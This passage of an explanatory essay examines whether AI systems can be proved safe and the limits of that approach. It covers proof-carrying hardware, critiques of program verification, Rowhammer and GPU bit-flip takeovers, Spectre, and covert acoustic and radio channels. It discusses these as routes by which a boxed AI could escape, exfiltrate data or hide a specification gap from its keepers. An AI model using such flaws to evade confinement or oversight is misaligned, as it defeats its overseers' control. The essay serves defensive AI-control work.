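Neither neuron can exceed 1, so the power can't exceed 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the heater safe. It doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons can't both reach their maximum at once, which keeps the power from ever exceeding 1. A better proof divides the range of b into ten equal parts and bounds the power in each. If b is between 0.3 and 0.4, for example, the first neuron is at most 0.7 and the second at most 0.4, so the power is at most 1.1. The same bound holds in the other nine parts, so the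 heater is safe for every possible pair of readings.

Dividing up the inputs soon takes too much computation. A network with 20 inputs, each divided into ten parts, would need 10^20 separate calculations. Practical tools divide the problem more cleverly, and in 2023 Dalrymple reported that formal methods were becoming applicable to some AI systems with more than 10^8 parameters. But GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many. Even the heater proof covers only the power setting, so proving that the room never gets too hot would also require a model of the room.

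Ammann writes that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She considers certificates more promising. A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence guarantees the property. For example, suppose a controller is meant to bring a temperature to its target. If some quantity is zero only at the target and shrinks by at least half at each step, the temperature must approach the target from any starting point. An AI can search for such a quantity, and a small trusted program can check it.

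A power grid has an agreed measure of stability and equations that describe its behavior, but a general-purpose AI that talks to people and writes software has no agreed specification of harm and no adequate model of everything its work might affect. Neither ARIA nor Anthropic reports a proof that such an AI is safe.

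## Proving the AI and its hardware safe together

A proof about an AI's program normally assumes the hardware can be trusted. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to prove the hardware safe as well. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose computers that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys a set of rules. They call this the only path to guaranteed control of a highly capable AI, because even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible.

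The program comes with its proof as proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula developed in the 1990s for simpler properties. Provably compliant hardware runs only code that carries such a proof. Its rules are provable contracts, which secure hardware checks before allowing a physical action, such as a drone taking off or a factory making a chip. Other contracts control who may change the rules, for example by requiring a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, then move on to the processors that run AI and the factories that make them.

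### One program's path through the scheme

Suppose a drone has a rule that no program may tell it to fly higher than 100 metres. An AI submits a program that takes a requested height, h, and sends a target height, t, to the flight controls:

```
if h > 100 then t := 100 else t := h
send t
```

The submission would go through these steps:

1. The drone's owners publish the rule that t ≤ 100 whenever a program sends t.
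2. The AI supplies the program and a proof that it obeys the rule.
3. A small trusted program reads the code and works out what the proof must establish. The code has two branches, so there are two statements: if h > 100, then 100 ≤ 100; and if h ≤ 100, then h ≤ 100.
4. A proof checker examines every step of the AI's proof of these statements.
5. If all the steps are valid, the hardware runs the program. Otherwise it refuses.
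6. Before the drone takes off, a contract may impose other conditions, such as a digitally signed permit from an aviation authority.

If the AI had written "if h > 1000" instead, the second statement would be "if h ≤ 1000, then h ≤ 100". This is false when h is 500, so no valid proof exists and the drone rejects the program. It would also reject the original, safe program if the proof contained a mistake.

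Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss of speed, because the operating system can keep a record of which programs it has checked. It must then confirm that the program it runs is exactly the one it checked, or someone could change the 100 to 1,000 after the check.

### Why the author of the program may be hostile

In this scheme, an AI may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". As with Claude's proofs about software libraries, nobody has to trust the author. Tegmark and Omohundro say people need to understand only the specification and the checker. The checker does the same job as Christiano's arbiter, except that it decides which programs may run.

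A hostile author can still exploit anything the rule leaves out. The drone's rule doesn't prevent a program from flying it into a crowd at a height of two metres. If h is −500, even the approved program sends the drone towards the ground. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. An untrusted AI could help, but it might not report a gap it intended to exploit.

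A hostile AI could also exploit flaws in the hardware. Suppose the drone's processor adds correctly except that it makes 20 + 30 equal 5,000. An AI that has found this flaw can submit a program that sets t to 20 + 30, with a valid proof that t is at most 100. The drone approves the program and then heads for 5,000 metres. So if a hostile AI may write the programs, the scheme has to cover the hardware as well as the abstract machine.

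Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the approved programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They would use networks to discover useful methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code. They expect no loss of performance, because a network's special strength is its ability to learn, which a finished program no longer needs. But the ordinary code might be as long and tangled as the network, and just as hard to prove anything about. They also acknowledge that an AI may need roughly human-level ability to turn its own knowledge into code, in which case the method could arrive too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI study the network from outside.

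### The hardware assumption becomes a theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro want to derive the hardware assumption from precise models of the hardware and of what an attacker can do to it. The theorem would have to look something like this:

```
If    the model of physics is accurate enough for this device,
and   the makers built this device to the proven design,
and   attackers have only the abilities listed,
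then  the device runs only programs that carry a valid proof.
```

They suggest handling the physics by treating the device as an approximate computation and proving how large the errors can get. Someone at the factory could also add a flaw that is not in the design. They cite a chip attack in which a rarely used instruction gradually charges a hidden capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. They propose protecting the factory, tracking each chip after it leaves, and designing chips that are easier to inspect.

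Attackers may also tamper with a finished device. It could have sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure and electric and magnetic fields, and erase its secret keys when they detect an attack. A laboratory machine might also destroy its dangerous materials. These responses stop an attacker from taking over the device but make it easy to disable. An attacker might also deceive the sensors, so Tegmark and Omohundro propose comparing readings from several. They accept that someone with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, so they want a network of devices that can survive such losses.

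All of this is on their list of unsolved problems. If researchers solved them, people would still have to trust that certain conditions hold, but these would be specific enough for engineers to examine one at a time.

### Fetzer's argument against program verification

The philosopher James Fetzer had already argued that no proof could guarantee what a physical machine does. In *Program verification* (1988), he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause a machine to behave in certain ways. People can prove theorems about an algorithm, but they can learn what a program causes a machine to do only from experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

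The article caused an uproar, which the logician Jon Barwise described in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). One angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused Fetzer of wrongly assuming that verification is meant to provide an absolute guarantee. Fetzer had some reason to assume this, because Hoare had written that people can, in principle, work out everything a program will do from its text alone. But Hoare had also made an exception for unreliable electronics, which is close to Fetzer's point.

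Other critics replied that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is small. They thought anyone who denied a useful connection between the two would also have to reject physical science. Barwise agreed that we can use mathematics to learn about machines, but insisted that a correctness proof is about a model of the computer and applies to the real computer only as far as the model fits. He called confusing the model with the computer the "Fallacy of Identification", and thought some defenders of verification had committed it. He also thought models of computers are better than most models, since people build computers and know how they work.

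In *Fetzer* (2019), Peter Ladkin refutes the claim that verification is always impossible with a counterexample. If a specification is true whatever happens, there is a one-step proof that any program meets it, even on a physical machine. Such a guarantee is worthless, however, and Fetzer needs only the narrower claim that nobody can prove that a program meets a specification that a broken machine would violate.

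Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof software Isabelle, says in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that the argument works only against people who want to give up testing. The seL4 developers still test their kernel's speed, the parts that are assumed correct in the proofs, and whether verified functions do what people expected. But Paulson doesn't think testing can replace proof. An experienced driver can predict from a short drive how a car will handle on a steep hill, but a computer that works well in tests might still fail under one very specific condition, like a car that explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

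### What the VIPER proofs covered

In the late 1980s, British companies were selling a microprocessor called VIPER and claiming there was a proof that the chip met its specification. The Ministry of Defence's research establishment at Malvern had designed it for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations, where a failure could kill people. The designers kept it simple enough to analyse and made it stop whenever it detected an error.

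Avra Cohn, who carried out the main proofs at Cambridge, objected to the advertising in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). The designers had described VIPER at several levels of detail, and the evidence connecting the levels was uneven:

| Descriptions compared | Evidence that they agree |
|---|---|
| What each instruction does, and the steps that carry it out | A complete formal proof |
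| What each instruction does, and the main units of the chip with the connections between them | An unfinished formal proof |
| The main units, and the individual logic gates | Simulation, but no formal proof |
| The logic gates, and a physical chip | Tests of actual chips |

The complete proof did not check the chip's arithmetic. Both descriptions used the same symbol for the unit that does the arithmetic, so Cohn never had to work out what that unit does, and the proof would not have revealed a mistake like the Pentium's. The unfinished proof did cover arithmetic and ran to several million steps. It assumed that nobody reset the chip in the middle of an instruction and that the memory always responded in time.

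Cohn found errors in the two most abstract descriptions, but the chips did not contain them, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. A correct description would therefore not have guaranteed a correct chip. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines by mistake when she turned a diagram into logic. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and noticed the error only later, without a systematic search.

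She concluded that people cannot prove theorems about a chip or a designer's intention, only that one description matches another. She guessed, while calling the guess inexpert, that this kind of correctness contributes fairly little to a real system's reliability compared with factors such as staff training and mechanical parts.

NASA commissioned a separate review. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) agreed that the evidence did not support the claim that the design had been proved down to the gates. The top-level specification left out several safety features, including the one that halts the chip if its memory doesn't respond. It also never established that VIPER's addition instruction adds signed numbers correctly, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a program computes 2 + (−3).

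John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, accepted Fetzer's point about physical devices in his foreword to the review. Chips wear out, he wrote, and "ultimately physics makes its own rules". His team had put almost as much work into guarding against breakdowns as into getting the design right. Chips of a later version ran in pairs that stopped if their results differed. The team also paid for a second, independent gate-level design, in case the design software or manufacturing process introduced faults.

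### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the larger problem is the world outside the computer. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers formally checked its landing software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

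Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that machines for making DNA should not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson replied that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1,400 terabytes, so a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes.

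He also asked how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. He thought people would have to keep inspecting the machine for as long as they relied on the proof.

Omohundro replied that he wanted something much simpler than a simulation of the human body. A DNA machine could refuse any sequence that a governing body had not approved with a digital signature. The proof would then need to show only that the machine enforces this rule, which requires no model of human biology. This is a good way to secure the machine, but the people who sign must still make the hard judgement of which sequences are safe, and the machine will make a dangerous one if they approve it by mistake.

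He added that people can often prove limits on a system without simulating it. His example was a weight on an ideal spring, whose total energy, E, stays the same. If m is the mass of the weight, v its speed, x its distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring, then:

```
½mv² + ½kx² = E,   so   x ≤ √(2E/k)
```

With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 2 newtons per metre, the weight can never get more than 1 metre from its resting point, however long it swings. The limit still holds with friction, which only removes energy. But if someone pushes the weight, the energy increases and the limit no longer holds. Another participant doubted that such a simple rule exists for a complex neural network. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still prove that it stays within set limits.

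The limits are easiest to state when they concern the program itself. One participant thought it feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but saw no way to prove that its ordinary-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. That proof would need a model of the database that included the bug.

Omohundro also compared his proposal to bridge-building, where engineers follow precise rules and failures are rare. A critic replied that the rules work because the engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still build a bad one. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not hold up against powerful hostile AIs, and saw this as a reason for stricter proofs.

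He conceded that people can't prevent physical hardware failures in general, but wrote that they can calculate limits on how likely failures are and reduce the damage. He also admitted that his plan eventually requires every AI to run on one proven infrastructure, and that the greatest danger comes before then.

### Which objections defeat a proof about a device

Fetzer's argument defeats any claim that a theorem alone establishes what a particular device will do, including the statement in *Provably safe systems* that breaking a contract would be "provably physically impossible". Better proof software won't help, because people can get the missing information about the device only by examining it.

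The argument doesn't refute a conditional theorem. Engineers can prove that a device won't run unapproved programs if certain conditions hold, and then test whether they do. Most of Cohn's complaints were about conditions that the advertising left out or work that nobody had finished, and better proofs could deal with those. Inspection will always be needed to address her point that a chip may not match its description and Dickson's question about the machine on the bench.

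Dickson's objection about simulating bodies and brains applies to specifications that mention distant effects, such as "this DNA will harm nobody", but not to a rule about signatures or a maximum height. People can therefore have fairly strong guarantees about narrow rules now, but will have to wait for most of the guarantees they really want.

The replies to Fetzer are less reassuring when the opponent is an AI. Barwise and Paulson are right that applied mathematics works well with imperfect models, but a hostile AI, unlike the wind on a bridge, would search for the places where the engineer's model is wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme has a partial defence, because the rules can require a proof that a program uses only operations that engineers have tested thoroughly, though the tests may have missed a flaw.

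Tegmark and Omohundro also give a more general reason for insisting on proof. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. A computer has finitely many states, so they infer that if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate safety, and a powerful AI may find it. This is correct for an abstract machine, although the proof might be too long to use, since one gigabyte of memory alone has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states. For a physical device, the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation. The device may be safe for a reason the axioms leave out, or unsafe because one of them is false.

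### Hardware that already refuses programs

Parts of the scheme exist in ordinary products. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate section of its chips that stores secret keys, generates random numbers and does encryption. They said Intel's Software Guard Extensions provide similar functions. These components protect secrets, as a provable contract would need to, but they don't check proofs about programs.

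Phones come closer to refusing unapproved programs. When an iPhone starts, it checks Apple's digital signature on the operating system and won't load a version that fails. It also requires apps to be signed. A signature identifies who approved a program and shows that nobody has changed it since, whereas the proof in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme would show something about what the program does. An iPhone will therefore run a faulty program if its signature is valid.

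## Hardware flaws that a confined program can exploit

A sandbox, a verified kernel and a phone that checks signatures all rely on memory that changes only when something writes to it. But on many memory chips, a program can read some bits so often that it changes others it has no permission to write.

### How reading one row of memory changes another

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read any bit, the chip opens its whole row, which drains the cells, and then recharges them. Charge also leaks over time, so the memory recharges every row at a fixed interval, usually 64 milliseconds.

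Manufacturers fit more memory on a chip by making the cells smaller and packing them closer together, which makes it harder to keep the cells from affecting one another. Opening a row can move a little charge into or out of the cells in the rows beside it. One opening does no damage, but a chip can open a row roughly every 50 nanoseconds, over a million times between two recharges, and the losses add up. If a weak cell loses enough charge before its next recharge, its bit flips, an effect called Rowhammer. Ordinary programs rarely cause it, because the processor keeps copies of frequently used data in a faster memory, the cache, and seldom has to reopen the same row.

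Yoongu Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel, described the problem in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014). They tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and produced errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. In the most sensitive module, opening a row 139,000 times was enough to cause an error. That is about a ninth of the number of openings that fit between two recharges. In the worst modules, about one cell in 1,700 could flip.

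In later memory, bits flip after fewer row openings. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports that researchers have flipped bits with about 10,000 openings in DDR4, the next standard for computer memory, and with 4,800 in a type used in phones.

### Escapes through flipped bits

Kim's team expected that someone could use the effect to take over a computer, but left the attempt to others. In 2015 Seaborn and Dullien succeeded in two ways and described both on the blog of Project Zero, Google's security research team.

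One program escaped from Native Client, a Google sandbox that inspected a program's machine code and ran it only if every instruction was safe. Native Client relied on the code staying unchanged after the inspection. A flipped bit in memory could turn a safe instruction into an unsafe one, and the program could read its own code to check whether this had happened. It could exploit 13 per cent of the possible flips. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to check a program's proof once and keep a record of the result would have the same weakness on memory whose bits can be flipped in this way.

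The second program ran as an ordinary user's program on Linux and gained control of the whole machine. It flipped a bit in a page table, which determines which parts of memory a program may use. It could then rewrite its own page table and reach all of memory. Neither escape needed a software bug, so proving the software correct would not have prevented either one.

Google changed Native Client to reject the cache-flushing instruction that both programs had used to force the processor to access the memory chips. Operating systems could not stop ordinary programs from using this instruction. Seaborn and Dullien warned that the problem would be more serious if normal memory reads could flip bits without it, because web pages might then be able to flip bits too.

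Daniel Gruss, Clémentine Maurice and Stefan Mangard soon showed in *Rowhammer.js* that a web page could flip bits. A script in a browser can't empty the cache directly, so it has to displace the cached data by reading a lot of other data, which is slower. It also can't see where its data is in physical memory. These limits make it hard to get from flipping a bit to controlling the computer. In 2021 another team's attack, SMASH, took over the Firefox browser in 15 minutes on average, but it depended on the operating system giving the browser memory in large unbroken blocks.

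By then manufacturers had added a defence to DDR4 chips. The chip tracks the rows that programs open most often and gives the neighbouring rows an extra recharge. But it can track only a few rows at a time, and in 2020 researchers found that opening many rows at once defeated the defence on roughly 30 per cent of the DDR4 modules they tested.

### From the graphics card to the whole machine

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors, which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card in *GPUHammer*. They produced only eight bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, but by changing an AI model's weights, they reduced its accuracy by up to 80 per cent.

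In April 2026, two teams independently used bit flips in a graphics card's memory to take control of the computer the card was plugged into. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards for six hours each. Bits flipped on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards, but on none of the eight newer cards, which use a different type of memory. Once the team had found a suitable weak cell on one A6000, their program took an average of 63 seconds to gain access to all of the host computer's memory. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues found more than 1,100 flips on the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and gained full administrator rights on the host.

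Both attacks worked only with two protections switched off. The first is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that it can repair a single flipped bit. Hu and colleagues write that it is off by default on these cards because it takes up memory and slows the card down. The second is the IOMMU, a part of the host that limits which areas of main memory a device may use. It is also off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Either protection would have kept the attacks from reaching the host's memory. seL4's proofs assume that any device with direct access to memory behaves correctly, but in these attacks a program with no special rights made the card misbehave.

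The next day, a third team showed in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) that the IOMMU is not enough to protect the host. The card must share some memory with its driver, the host software that controls it. The driver relied on what the card wrote there, and corrupted data made it overwrite parts of the operating system. A verified driver might have stopped this attack, which combined a hardware flaw with mistakes in the driver. The attack still needed error correction to be off, as it was by default at two cloud companies that rented out such cards. The same method could copy a language model's parameters from the card's memory.

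NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence, but researchers found a way round this too. In August, after that discovery, OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, passed on updated guidance from NVIDIA. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of card, up to 500 times as many as Hu and colleagues had reported.

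So many bits flip that some of the flips fall close together. The cards appear to protect each group of 16 bytes with one extra byte, which is enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a fourth bit, in which case the card changes that correct bit and keeps running. In tests on an A6000 with error correction switched on, this happened once, while the card detected a double error 94 times. The double errors also helped the attack, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects one.

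| Attack | Error correction | IOMMU | What the program gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Off | Not involved | Damage to an AI model in the card's memory |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach | Off | On | Control of the host |
| GPUThor, double error | On | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUThor, triple error | On | On | Control of the host |

With error correction on, the attack took about four days to prepare and under two minutes to carry out. The team demonstrated it on one model of card and found no bit flips on the newer cards they tried or on cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The data-centre processors that run the largest AI models generally use HBM. Other researchers have flipped bits in an older generation of HBM, but no one in this line of research has reported taking over a host through an HBM card.

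### Secrets that leak from a working processor

Spectre, an attack that researchers made public in January 2018, leaks secrets from processors that meet their specifications, unlike chips that flip bits. To save time, a modern processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. Suppose a sandbox lets a program read item number n from a list of 100, after checking that n is at most 100. If the program asks for item 5,000, the processor may guess that the check will succeed and fetch the item before the check finishes. That item lies outside the list and could be part of a password. When the check fails, the processor discards the work, so the program never receives the item directly.

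But the discarded work can leave traces in the cache. If the secret affected which data the processor loaded, that data is now faster to read, and a program that can measure time can use the difference to infer the secret. Every official result is still correct, and a proof about the sandbox would remain valid if, like most such proofs, it used an abstract machine with no cache or clock.

Ross McIlroy and colleagues at Google spent months trying to protect Chrome's JavaScript engine from Spectre attacks, and reported the results in *Spectre Is Here to Stay* (2019). Until then, browsers had relied partly on the programming language to keep one site's code from reading another site's data, because the language provides no way to request that data. The team concluded that no language can enforce this separation by itself on current processors. Untrusted code could read everything in its own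 address space, the memory that one running program uses. They found no complete software defence, and one variant of the attack defeated every software defence they could think of.

Making the clock less precise did not solve the problem either, since an attacker can repeat or magnify a small delay until a coarse clock shows it. Dalrymple's proposal to keep all clocks out of the box therefore requires the keepers to make sure that the program has no way left to measure time.

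Chrome responded to Spectre by putting different sites in separate processes, so that each site had fewer secrets within reach. An AI's keepers can go further and store nothing on its computer that they don't want it to read. Spectre lets a program read memory but not write to it, so an AI couldn't escape using Spectre alone, but it might escape using a password it stole that way.

### Signals by sound and radio

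Computers also leak information to the outside through microphone audio. In 2024, Schneier on Security described research with three demonstrations of this. In one, researchers recovered a secret signing key from the other person's computer during a voice call. In another, they worked out which web page someone was loading. In the third, set in the video game Counter-Strike, a player could detect a hidden opponent because drawing the scene left faint traces in the opponent's audio. One reader of the post thought the key theft would probably work only in a laboratory.

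Those computers gave off signals by accident. A program that deliberately varies its computer's workload can produce much clearer ones. Mordechai Guri, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has built many such programs with colleagues. Fansmitter (2016) varied the speed of a computer's fans to send up to 900 bits per hour to a phone up to eight metres away. AIR-FI (2020) made the memory circuits of a computer with no Wi-Fi hardware emit radio waves in the Wi-Fi band, and sent up to 100 bits per second over a few metres.

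These rates are enough for a short message but not for an AI to send out a copy of itself. At 900 bits per hour, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes 17 minutes. Sending a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take about 890 years even at 100 bits per second. In both of Guri's experiments, a nearby receiver was already listening for the signal. Keepers can therefore deal with most of this risk by shielding the room and keeping phones and other computers out of it.

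### Circuits that nobody designed

Guri chose which physical effects to use. In two older experiments, a search that used no knowledge of physics found effects its designers had not considered.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson set out to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. He used a reconfigurable chip, whose connections can be changed by loading new data. A computer generated random circuits, tested each one on the real chip, and bred new circuits from the best with small random changes. Each circuit could use 100 of the chip's cells and had no clock. An engineer would have wanted a clock, because a signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

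After a few thousand generations, the search produced a circuit that distinguished the tones almost perfectly. Some of its cells had no connection to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. These cells were apparently affecting the rest of the circuit through the power supply or some other physical coupling that the chip's specification leaves out. The circuit also performed worse on a different part of the same chip, and worked properly only within a temperature range of about 10 degrees Celsius.

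In *The Evolved Radio* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe using a similar search to look for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Some of the circuits that scored well were instead radio receivers, which amplified signals from nearby desktop computers and used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. They scored well because circuits were scored on the wave at the output, regardless of its source.

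For boxing, a receiver is more worrying than a transmitter, because Dalrymple's argument requires that only the chosen inputs get in. But the experiments were easier than an escape would be, because the search could rewire the hardware directly and the experimenters scored every attempt on the physical device. A program on an ordinary processor can only choose among the processor's instructions, and it usually gets no feedback about their physical effects. Rowhammer does give feedback, since a program can read its own memory to see whether a bit has flipped.

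Bit flips can also give the program information about the card it is running on, though not about people or viruses. Flips tend to recur in the same cells, and the weak cells differ from card to card. Hu and colleagues found between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte among the 16 A6000 cards that had flips. A program that should be deterministic can therefore produce different results on two cards of the same model.

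### How hard these attacks are, and what stops them

An attacker who uses Rowhammer has to know how the target's memory is laid out and where the driver puts its tables. The researchers worked this out on their own cards, with weeks to experiment and freedom to restart after a crash. An AI in a box might have only one machine to practise on, and most badly aimed bit flips would crash it or do nothing. All the known escapes of 2026 went through software.

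The AI must also be able to run its own code. A language model that only produces text has almost no control over how often the card opens a given memory row, because the software around it performs much the same sequence of multiplications whatever the text is about. An agent that writes and runs programs can control how often rows are opened on the machine that runs them. Keepers can run those programs on a cheap, separate computer without a graphics card and limit how long each one runs.

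Operators can also notice attacks, because a card with error correction counts the errors it repairs, and a sudden rise is a warning. In the GPUThor tests, double errors crashed the card about once an hour. The quieter preparation that took four days avoided these crashes, but it would still have caused errors that the card counted. Lin and colleagues point out that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so someone has to act on the warning early.

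A stronger defence is to run the same deterministic program on three machines and have a separate device compare every result. The program would have to corrupt all three in the same way at the same moment. Suppose each has a 24-gigabyte card as weak as the worst in the GPUThor tests, where about one bit in 22,750 could flip, and that the weak cells are scattered at random:

```
weak cells on one card           24 × 377,552          ≈  9 million
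weak on two given cards          9 million / 22,750    ≈  400
weak on all three cards          400 / 22,750          ≈  0.02
```

There is only about a 2 per cent chance that all three cards share even one weak cell. Any two share about 400, so the device should stop everything at the first disagreement instead of accepting the majority's answer. Cards from one production batch might share more weak cells, so buying different models would be safer if the keepers can make them compute identical results.

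Manufacturers could remove the flaw by counting how often each row is opened and recharging its neighbours in time. Current standards include a command called refresh management, which gives busy memory extra time to recharge. Hu and colleagues cite research finding that processors with DDR5, the latest standard, don't use it. Refresh management may also leak information. In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated side channels on graphics cards that exploit this defence. The extra recharging causes delays that depend on how heavily programs use the memory, so one program's timing can reveal another's activity.

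People found all of these flaws, in chips that other people had designed and tested. The tracking defence in DDR4 and error correction on graphics cards both stopped every attack known when they were introduced or recommended, and both later failed. Anyone confining an AI more capable than its designers should expect it to find unknown flaws, and can learn little about how many remain from a list of those already repaired. They can do more by removing what the attacks have in common, such as a free choice of which memory to read, a clock, or a receiver in the room. Encrypted computation completely removes the free choice of memory, but it is enormously slower. Physical separation limits the damage if the AI breaks out anyway.

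## Hardware errors that undermine a proof without an attacker

A provably safe AI doesn't search its own computer for flaws, so the only bit flips that threaten it are those caused by an outsider or by chance. Chance errors matter because the proof assumes there are none. How much they matter depends on how often they occur, how many go unnoticed, and what the corrupted number was used for.

### Flipped bits and wrong sums

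A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a working memory chip. *Characterizing Memory Failures Using Benford's Law* (Ferreira and Levy, 2021) classes this as a transient fault, because it does no lasting damage and the error disappears when the computer next writes to that location. A permanent fault, such as a bit stuck at 1, can produce a huge number of errors.

Published error rates therefore need careful reading. Google's field study *DRAM Errors in the Wild* found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours for each megabit of memory. That works out at an average of 1,800 to 5,000 errors a year in a one-gigabyte module, but all the errors in a given year came from about 8 per cent of modules.

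Processors also make mistakes, and they have less protection against them than memory does. A defective processor may occasionally multiply two numbers wrongly without the hardware or software detecting the error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described "mercurial" processor cores at Google that had passed their factory tests. Google and Facebook were each finding a few such cores per several thousand machines. A small change to a program could make the errors much more or less frequent.

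Meta (2025) describes how one wrong computation led to missing rows in a data-processing job. It puts the current rate of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for Google's chips. For one type of server, several days of testing before use found only 12 per cent of the machines that turned out to be defective.

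### Updating Dalrymple's estimate

In a comment on *Side-channels* in 2022, Dalrymple cited a rate of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. He estimated that training GPT-3 took 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults in the whole run is then:

```
lowest      0.2 / 1,000,000,000  ×  1,000,000   =  0.0002
highest      20 / 1,000,000,000  ×  3,000,000   =  0.06
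```

Even the highest figure means only about a 6 per cent chance of a single fault. Dalrymple was arguing that a boxed AI could learn nothing from memory errors. Six per cent is too low an estimate of how often a proof's hardware assumption fails, because it leaves out processor faults. It may also undercount memory faults. If "device" means one memory chip, as it often does in this research, a machine with a hundred chips would have a hundred times as many faults.

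Better measurements now exist. For *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026), Lei, Zheng and colleagues monitored 35 million hours of graphics processor (GPU) time during AI training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and confirmed 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier reports from Meta and Google. Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

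In Google's data, a typical defective AI chip produced a wrong output about once in every 1,100 hours of checked work, and roughly one chip in a thousand is defective.

| Source | Events counted | Rate per billion device-hours | Expected in 1 to 3 million device-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, in *Side-channels* | Memory faults | 0.2 to 20 | 0.0002 to 0.06 |
| Meta's Llama 3 figures, from Ma and colleagues | Interruptions blamed on silent corruption | About 290 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
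| Lei and colleagues | Confirmed incidents of silent corruption | About 510 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Mitra and colleagues | Wrong outputs, averaged over good and bad chips | About 920 | 0.9 to 2.7 |

The last three rows count different things, but their rates are within a factor of about three of each other. Even the lowest is 14 times Dalrymple's highest rate. Training runs have also grown, and those 54 days of Llama 3 training alone took about 21 million GPU-hours.

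An error during training can't invalidate a proof about the finished AI, because the proof starts from whatever parameters training produced. The danger comes from errors that occur while the AI runs. At ByteDance's rate, an AI running on 1,000 GPUs would have four or five incidents of silent corruption a year.

Every incident that Lei and colleagues confirmed came from a lasting defect, and the same GPU went wrong again after anywhere from seconds to days. One faulty GPU passed every test after a restart, then failed again a month later.

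Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in testing before the GPUs went into service, while 40 per cent appeared after about a year of use. A year without errors is therefore weaker evidence about the next year than it seems. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs, partly because the errors depend on the data being processed. One GPU multiplied wrongly only when its inputs fell within certain ranges. A program that happens to use numbers in such a range could trigger the error repeatedly, much as some ordinary-looking divisions repeatedly gave wrong answers on the Pentium.

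### Three copies and a majority vote

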